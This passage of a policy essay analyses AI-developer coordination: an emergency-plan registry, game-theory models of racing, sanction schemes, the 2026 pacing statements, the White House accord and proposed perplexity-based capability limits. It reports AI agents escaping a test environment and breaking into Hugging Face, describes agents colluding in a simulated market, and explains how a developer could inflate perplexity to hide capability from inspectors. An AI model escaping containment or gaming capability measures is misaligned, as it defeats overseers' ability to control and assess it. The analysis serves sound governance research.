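
Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. An independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. Many people could read the scenarios, but only the organisations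 involved and the authority would see the plans.

Several incentives would encourage organisations to take these plans seriously. A good plan could earn a developer lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A developer could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the trigger in its own plan was met. Scores for plan quality would affect how closely auditors examined each company and how much capital it had to hold. Regular drills would test the plans, and the lessons would go back into the library of scenarios.

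To see what the registry would do in Mengesha's example of a cyber disruption that compromises biosafety, suppose that an attacker uses an AI agent to break into the software that controls air pressure and door locks at several high-security laboratories. The organisations involved might have filed these plans, which are invented:

| Who files | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | An account uses the model to attack a laboratory | Suspend the account at once |
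| Cybersecurity agency | An attack affects more than one laboratory | Keep the attacker's account open for six hours to trace it |
| Laboratory | The main control software fails | Switch to backup controls in the cloud |
| Cloud provider | A customer's systems show signs of a break-in | Disconnect the customer |
| Health agency | A laboratory reports a possible leak | Test staff and warn nearby hospitals |

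Each of the five plans looks sensible alone, but the developer would close the account that the cybersecurity agency wants to watch, and the cloud provider would cut off the laboratory's backup controls. The health agency would wait for a report that no other plan tells anyone to send. Anyone who read the plans together could find these problems in an afternoon.

The developer's own safety policy might not help. Mengesha points out that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set triggers for each type of hazard separately. In this attack the model gives no biological advice, so a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon wouldn't detect the danger.

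Small improvements in each organisation's response can make the whole response much more likely to work. If all five have to do their part, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the whole response works 59% of the time. Raising each chance to 97% raises that figure to 86%.

The reliance on cloud services in this example is realistic. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes how power grids, transport and communications increasingly depend on AI, which in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. Failures can therefore spread in both directions, which is a good reason for infrastructure operators, as well as developers, to file plans. *Load-Bearing* also argues for acting soon, because changes become more expensive once operators have built AI into their systems.

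### What nuclear, health and infrastructure rules can teach

Mengesha takes three precedents from other fields. One is the International Health Regulations, which require governments to report certain disease outbreaks and other health emergencies to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing them. Other countries can then start to prepare before anybody is sure how serious the event is.

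The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates incidents from 1 (an anomaly) to 7 (a major accident such as Chernobyl), so officials in different countries don't have to negotiate what "serious" means during an emergency. In the United States, federal sector risk management agencies each take the lead for part of the country's critical infrastructure and bring owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information.

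In the laboratory attack, similar arrangements would settle when the laboratory must report, how it describes the failure and who calls the first meeting. Deciding who calls the meeting would be difficult because the attack involves cybersecurity, biology and AI, and three agencies could each expect another to lead. Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents have less clear boundaries than nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks.

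The precedents also work mainly by sharing information. The World Health Organization cannot fine a government that reports an outbreak late, and a government that fears losing trade and tourism may have a strong reason to delay. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) treats the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. The reporting rules were already in force then, so having such rules isn't enough.

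The timing of past agreements is also discouraging. Wilkinson and colleagues find that lasting international rules usually follow a disaster. Chernobyl led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. Mengesha wants to build the institutions before a disaster, which the older regimes mostly did not manage. However, Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude from their case studies that governments respond better to a crisis when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Even a small registry might therefore be useful, because governments could expand it after an accident.

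### Would sharing plans change what anyone does?

Sharing plans helps most where organisations want the same result but don't know what the others will do. The five organisations in the laboratory attack all want to contain it. Their plans conflict because nobody compared them, and they can correct this without penalties.

Getting organisations to pay for preparation is harder. In the earlier example of a warning system that works only if all ten developers pay, a developer will want to pay if the other nine have credible plans to do so. But in the version where every payment helps a little, a developer that pays always ends up 1 worse off than if it hadn't paid, even if the other nine have credible plans to pay.

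Mengesha relies on both diagnoses. Mengesha attributes organisations' lack of preparation to free riding, since private returns favour speed while the benefits of resilience go to everyone. The case for the registry is more about mistrust. Mengesha suggests that transparency may substantially improve coordination without legal commitments, and cites the climate experiments described earlier. But Barrett and Dannenberg themselves blame the incentives in those experiments, not a lack of trust.

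The bonds and rewards could deal with free riding, but only together. Suppose that carrying out a serious plan costs a developer 1, filing it earns a reward R, and failing to carry it out forfeits a bond B. Both R and B then have to be greater than 1. If R is less than 1, the developer does better by filing a plan that promises nothing, so a bond without a reward only punishes developers that were willing to promise something. If B is less than 1, the developer does better by filing a serious plan, collecting the reward and forfeiting the bond instead of carrying out the plan.

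These incentives are missing from what Mengesha considers the minimum for a useful registry: a set of scenarios, organisations willing to file, a body to review the plans, and regular exercises. Such a registry would help with conflicting plans and perhaps with mistrust, but it would do little about free riding because it assumes organisations are willing to take part.

Mengesha replies that an imperfect mechanism now is better than a perfect one later, especially when institutions need time to learn. The health regulations are again the example, since countries' ability to carry them out still lags behind what they promised. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the early version not delaying the better one. Suppose a weak registry would prevent 10% of the harm from badly coordinated responses each year, and a strong one that takes five years to build would prevent 50%. Over ten years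 of equal danger, the weak one alone prevents one year's worth of harm and the strong one alone prevents 2.5. Starting with the weak one and replacing it after five years prevents three. But if the weak registry makes governments complacent and delays the strong one by two years, the total falls to 2.2, less than if they had waited for the strong one.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A developer may fail to cooperate for several reasons, and exchanging plans helps more with some than with others:

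| Obstacle | Remedy | Effect of sharing plans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that conflict | Joint review and drills | Large |
| Mistrust | Verification | Useful if others can check the plans |
| Free riding | Penalties, rewards or public funding | Small |
| Unclear thresholds | Shared standards | Shows where organisations disagree |
| A contest for a prize | A common rule | Small, and may reveal that the race is close |

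Verification would provide evidence that governments are keeping their promises, but they may not allow it. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. They add that the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home. Verification is also technically difficult. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that satellites can find large data centres but cannot show what is being trained inside them.

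Public funding is the textbook answer to free riding, but governments haven't paid for more preparation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan blame the way American government works. Preparation requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and decades of added procedures and veto points have made all of these difficult. A president can restrict AI companies acting almost alone, which makes restrictions tempting even where preparation would work better. If they are right, a new registry would face some of the same obstacles as the preparation it is meant to encourage.

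Shared standards can define a breach even if nobody knows where the real danger begins. For example, developers could agree to pause when a model passes a particular test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. They would then know when a rival had broken the agreement. Even then, a selfish developer would pause only if it faced a penalty for continuing or expected rivals to start racing in response.

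In a contest for first place, a common rule removes the reward for getting ahead, as in Gan's model. The rule needs verification and penalties, because a developer that secretly breaks it gains even more when its rivals obey. Filing emergency plans is a much smaller step, and the case for it doesn't show that a speed limit would be workable.

### Penalties that change the game

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) shows that universal obedience to a rule is a Nash equilibrium if the sanction for breaking it is greater than the most any agent could gain by breaking it while the others obey. The paper is about AI agents that trade and negotiate with each other, but the same mathematics applies to AI companies.

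In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing against a rival that holds back pays 4 instead of 3, so any sanction above 1 is enough. Pierucci and colleagues also describe obedience as a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. Their condition doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that holding back alone pays 0 instead of 1, and that the sanction is 1.5. A player's payoffs are then:

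| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium. The sanction has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a player needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. A sanction above 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the sanction would have to be above 4. A moderate penalty may therefore need to be combined with verification, since either one would fail alone.

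Pierucci and colleagues propose to apply sanctions through a "governance graph", a public list of the statuses an agent can have and the rules for moving between them. For example, an agent may go from active to warned, fined and then suspended, and return to active after a period of good behaviour. One program checks public records for violations and another imposes the consequences. Pierucci and colleagues contrast this with an instruction in an agent's prompt, which prohibits actions but sets no penalty for taking them.

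The results of a first test are in Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title. Pairs of AI agents ran competing firms in a simulated market and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. Firms in such a market can raise their profits at customers' expense by each concentrating on different products. The researchers carried out 90 runs under each set of rules, with six combinations of models:

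- With no rules against collusion, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs.
- With a governance graph and enforced sanctions, it occurred in 5.6%.
- A written ban in the prompt produced no reliable improvement over having no rules.

The experiment supports the idea that rules work better when violations are punished. It is less informative about AI companies or governments, because the program had access to the market outcomes it needed to detect violations, and the agents could not refuse the sanctions. A regulator sees only part of what a company does, and nobody can force both the United States and China to accept sanctions. In the experiment, cooperation between rivals also hurt customers, so the sanctions stopped it. An authority overseeing AI developers would have to encourage cooperation on safety while still preventing price fixing.

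### Capture, empty plans and other objections

Whoever controls the list of scenarios has a lot of influence over the registry. Mengesha warns that companies may try to keep the list short, and that agencies may try to lengthen it to expand their powers. The independent panel with rotating members is meant to prevent both. Large companies would still have a less obvious advantage, because they can afford staff to write excellent plans and would then receive more public computing power and government contracts.

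In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan worry about a different kind of expansion. They expect that a government trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation would have to license new models, then limit openly available ones, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. They compare this to the American government's abandoned attempts to restrict encryption software. Their objection applies much more to restrictions on releasing models than to a registry of emergency plans, but it would apply to the registry too if officials could use a poor score to block a release.

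Organisations may also file plans that they cannot or will not carry out. Drills can reveal when they are unable to act, and bonds can discourage them from refusing to, provided that the trigger is precise. If the trigger is "credible evidence of serious risk", a company can say that the evidence was not credible, but it cannot do so if the trigger is "two laboratories report failed controls within 24 hours". Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers, because vague ones preserve their freedom and their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

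Preparation can also create false confidence, which Mengesha acknowledges and proposes to limit through regular reviews. Even justified confidence can do harm by making a race look more acceptable. Suppose that, in the model by Abraham and colleagues with the values used earlier, better emergency planning reduced the shared cost of racing from 32 to 12. The assurance game would then become a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that would have raced anyway would each get 48 instead of 28, but countries that would have held back might each fall from 60 to 48, because restraint would no longer be an equilibrium. Preparation therefore clearly helps when a race is already under way, but it could undermine an agreement that depends on fear of the consequences.

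Koonin distinguishes rules about the use of AI, which can work within one country, from rules about developing more capable models, which no country can impose on the rest of the world. A country can prepare for emergencies whatever others do, so most of the registry avoids the objection, often made by critics of regulation, that a country with strict rules will fall behind. RAND suggests that a country's ability to manage AI risks may even become a competitive advantage, because accidents and misuse reduce what the country gains from AI. But developers would still have a reason to resist, because they would pay much of the cost while the advantage went to the country.

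Finally, a central registry could itself fail. Anyone who stole the plans would learn which triggers to avoid, and a mistake in a shared plan could lead every organisation to make the wrong move at once. Restricting access reduces the first danger. Mengesha favours compatible procedures over identical ones, which helps with the second, and suggests starting with national registries, agreements between two countries or trials in one industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) describes a project of similarly limited scope, in which the institute spent 100 days working with infrastructure owners and operators on AI-related cyber disruptions to services that protect lives. The institute planned to present its recommendations on 9 December 2026.

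### Resilience without an agreement

Some preparation doesn't require rivals to cooperate. Offline backups, for example, make a hospital safer whether or not AI developers trust each other. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that this kind of resilience should become central to managing AI risks, and calls it the most neglected defence today. The paper expects AI to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, which would limit what an agreement between a few developers could achieve.

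Kapoor and colleagues also argue that existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They would rather ask how to make trials faster and still safe, whereas some people ignore the delay and others treat it as a reason to expect little from AI. The same approach to emergencies would mean asking why a hospital takes weeks to install a security update, as well as how to stop a cyberattack.

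Their essay announces a research organisation and sets out its views, so it is more a programme than evidence that resilience works. The Knight essay offers some evidence from the history of cybersecurity, where software makers responded to internet worms with better testing, faster updates and payments to people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

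Resilience also helps less against a disaster that leaves no chance to recover. Backups can restore a hospital's records, but they wouldn't give people back control of an AI system they could no longer shut down. For that danger, the argument for cooperation between developers has to rest on prevention. The obstacles there are mistrust and the race to be first, and a registry of emergency plans has the least effect.

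## Did the agreements and proposals of 2026 address the failure?

Between July and December 2026, employees of AI companies, their chief executives and the American government responded publicly to the race with a petition, a plan for slower development, an accord on safety checks and a proposal to limit how capable AI may become. Six companies have signed the accord, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

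### The calls for a slower pace

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A week later, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and could then advance faster than people's ability to control it. They wrote that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

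John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can help developers in an assurance game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese article on the statement, reports that Anthropic supported it outright. OpenAI said the world might have to control the pace of AI at some point, and offered to help develop the means. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected the same day that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

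On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

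Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but it did not commit to slowing down on its own, because Amodei expects limits on speed to require coordination across the industry.

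Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. In that article, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says the companies seem to see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. His description fits an assurance game better, because in a one-off prisoner's dilemma a company would still race even with that assurance.

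### Would a slower pace protect the leader?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Huxiu reports that critics of the July statement had also accused leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation.

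Whether a limit favours the leader depends partly on what it restricts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a contest in which only the gaps between arrival dates affect who wins, so a rule that delayed every developer by the same number of months would leave the leader's advantage unchanged.

A ceiling on capability, by contrast, would let rivals catch up, because the leader would reach it first and then have to wait. A company that wanted to protect its lead should therefore prefer a speed limit to a ceiling. Either rule could still keep out newcomers if compliance were expensive, which is a good reason not to let the leading companies write the rules by themselves.

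### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta. The title is broader than it sounds. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The text is one page long and sets out four layers of checks:

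1. **Internal controls** monitor the capabilities and alignment of a company's models, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. **An internal team** makes sure that these controls work.
3. **An external auditor** or evaluator, independent of the company, examines them.
4. **A board committee**, also independent, oversees the results.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

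The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, its subsidiary. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the boards is weaker. Their committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report.

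These dates help show whether the companies do what they promised, but they are little help in judging the quality of the checks. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the commitments remain voluntary.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

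Gan applies his model to the accord and predicts that the accord will not slow the race. Its checks may lead companies to put more effort into safety, which lowers the risk even after the companies respond by speeding up. But each company gains as much as before from getting ahead, so it has no new reason to slow down. Making the four layers compulsory by law would not change this.

A company could still slow down voluntarily. Gan calculates what happens if one of three developers does so and the other two choose their best responses. All three start with 50% of their computing power in capability research and a 75% risk of catastrophe:

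| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if one developer restrains itself | Risk if the same share binds all three | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from the restrained developer's own models. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%, so their reaction lowers it by only another 4 percentage points. They slow down a little because each is now more likely to win and has more to lose in a catastrophe. They would instead speed up in response to a small amount of restraint by one developer if the prize were worth less than three times what a surviving developer is worth without it.

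Under Gan's formulas, the restrained developer finishes after 69 months and its rivals after about 20, so its chance of winning falls from 33% to about 1%. The world is safer, but the restrained developer's expected payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's payoff more than doubles.

The same formulas show what kind of game this is. Suppose each developer can choose only the 0.06% share (restrain) or the 50% share (race). The payoffs to one developer, in multiples of what it would be worth if it survived without the prize, are:

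| Own choice | Both rivals restrain | One rival races | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 1.59 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Race | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Racing gives each developer a higher payoff whatever its rivals do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. All three race and get 0.48 each, when they could have had 1.59 each by restraining themselves. Trust would make the problem worse, because a developer gains most from racing when both rivals restrain themselves. It would gain even more from a moderate breach than from an extreme one. If it put 5% into research while its rivals obeyed the rule, it would get about 2.7.

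Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go at the common rule's speed would not hold, but the developers in his model choose a speed once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain such a pledge without an enforcer because each can see the other break it and respond. Together, the two results imply that a pledge on speed needs either penalties or a reliable way to see what rivals are doing.

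### What a defender of audits can answer

A defender of the accord can reply that audits make it possible to check compliance with a later speed limit. In the example above, a developer gains about 1.1 from the best breach, so a penalty above that would deter it if auditors caught every breach. If they caught half, the penalty would have to be above 2.2, nearly three quarters of the value of the prize. Better audits would let a smaller penalty enforce a future rule. They could also help without a rule, by shortening the time in which a company can race secretly.

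Gan's model also leaves out part of what auditors do. An auditor that finds a fault may persuade a company to postpone a release or a training run, which slows development even if nobody has set a limit. Gan acknowledges that the model does not measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. The accord's auditors are to check safety controls, and the companies need not publish the results. To enforce a speed limit such as Gan's common rule, an auditor would instead have to know how much computing power a company uses for capability research, safety research and customers. The evaluators in Amodei's first step would be closer to this role, because they would have continuing access to training processes as well as finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, and compares the evaluators to the banking supervisors who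 sometimes work inside banks.

Companies that agreed on a speed limit might also break competition law, since rivals who jointly restrict what they develop can look like a cartel. Gan cites a warning by the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise such concerns. The US Department of Justice judges some joint ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this supports treating a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need the government's support.

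### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability instead of speed. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

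This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race up to a safety threshold and then advance only as fast as the threshold rises. The resemblance is closest if all developers must wait for the same threshold. If each developer can pass as soon as its own safeguards are ready, developers would still compete, either to make their models safe quickly or to convince whoever judges the safeguards.

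The limits need a unit of measurement, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. A language model reads a text and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (In practice it uses fragments of words.) Perplexity summarises how much probability the model gave to the words that really followed:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each correct word. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest value that a model may reach without further safeguards. The attraction is that one number can be calculated for very different models from the same text.

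Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, which can make it much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Developers who had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving their models without exceeding it.

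A developer could game the perplexity score by changing the last step of its model so that half of all probability is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. Each correct word then gets about half its former probability, and the perplexity doubles, for example from 6 to 12. But the model still ranks the words in the same order, so it can give the same answers as before. An inspector with full access to the model could find and reverse this change, but one who saw only the reported score could not.

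A limit on computing power would avoid this trick but has a similar weakness. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed the most to recent growth in capabilities, so a developer could stay within such a limit and still advance quickly.

The disagreement matters because, without an accepted measure, developers have no common way to recognise a breach of a limit. If OpenAI judged a rival by perplexity and the rival judged itself by another test, OpenAI could believe the rival was racing while the rival believed it was complying. OpenAI would then have a reason to race too. Suppose, for illustration, that such a misunderstanding had a 10% chance of ending the agreement each year. The agreement would have only a 59% chance of lasting five years, even if nobody meant to break it. Each developer also has an interest in a measure that overlooks its own strengths, which makes it harder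 to agree on one. Pachocki and Kaplan at least start from the same position, since both signed the July statement that asked for tools to control the pace.

### An agreement between the United States and China

None of the accord's signatories is Chinese, and a limit on American companies could help their Chinese rivals. Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead, and proposes coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible". One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the race might be harder than agreeing on nuclear arms control was during the Cold War.

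Verification is one reason for pessimism. Satellites could count missile silos, but checking what a data centre is training would take the kind of inspection that, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept. Martin gives another reason, describing a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. However, Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so an American slowdown might not provoke the response its critics fear.

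An agreement without China could also be useful. Suppose two American developers obey a binding rule while a Chinese developer races. In the table of payoffs above, each American developer then gets 0.54, slightly more than the 0.48 it would get if all three raced. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%, which makes up for their very small chance of winning the prize. The rule has to be binding because either American developer could raise its payoff from 0.54 to 0.92 by breaking it.

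Gan designed the model for companies in one country, and the only loss from defeat in it is a commercial prize. A government that regarded Chinese leadership in AI as a disaster would value the outcome much less, because the Chinese developer wins 96% of the time in this example. A less drastic rule would preserve more of the lead but remove less of the danger. The objection about China is therefore strongest for people who consider defeat nearly as bad as a catastrophe, and they would probably also demand the strictest verification before signing an agreement.

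### What the companies said and what they did

Company leaders have said clearly that they would accept a slower pace if others did too. These statements are informative because they could have cost the companies money. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to sell shares to the public. But by Aumann's argument, a company that intended to keep racing could have said the same.

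Their conduct is more mixed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards. Altman told employees that the company was considering slower development, and he postponed its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". A delayed launch is better evidence than a promise because it costs the company revenue. However, a company can hold back a finished model while continuing to develop the next one.

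On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more independent and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, according to Basu. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to break into outside systems.

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is a real concession, because it lets outsiders see methods that the company would normally keep secret. But it does little to weaken Anthropic's position in the race, since the company can go as fast as before while the evaluators watch. The accord has the same limitation. If all six companies have hired auditors by 31 December, they will have kept a promise about safety checks, but that won't show whether any of them would give up a lead.
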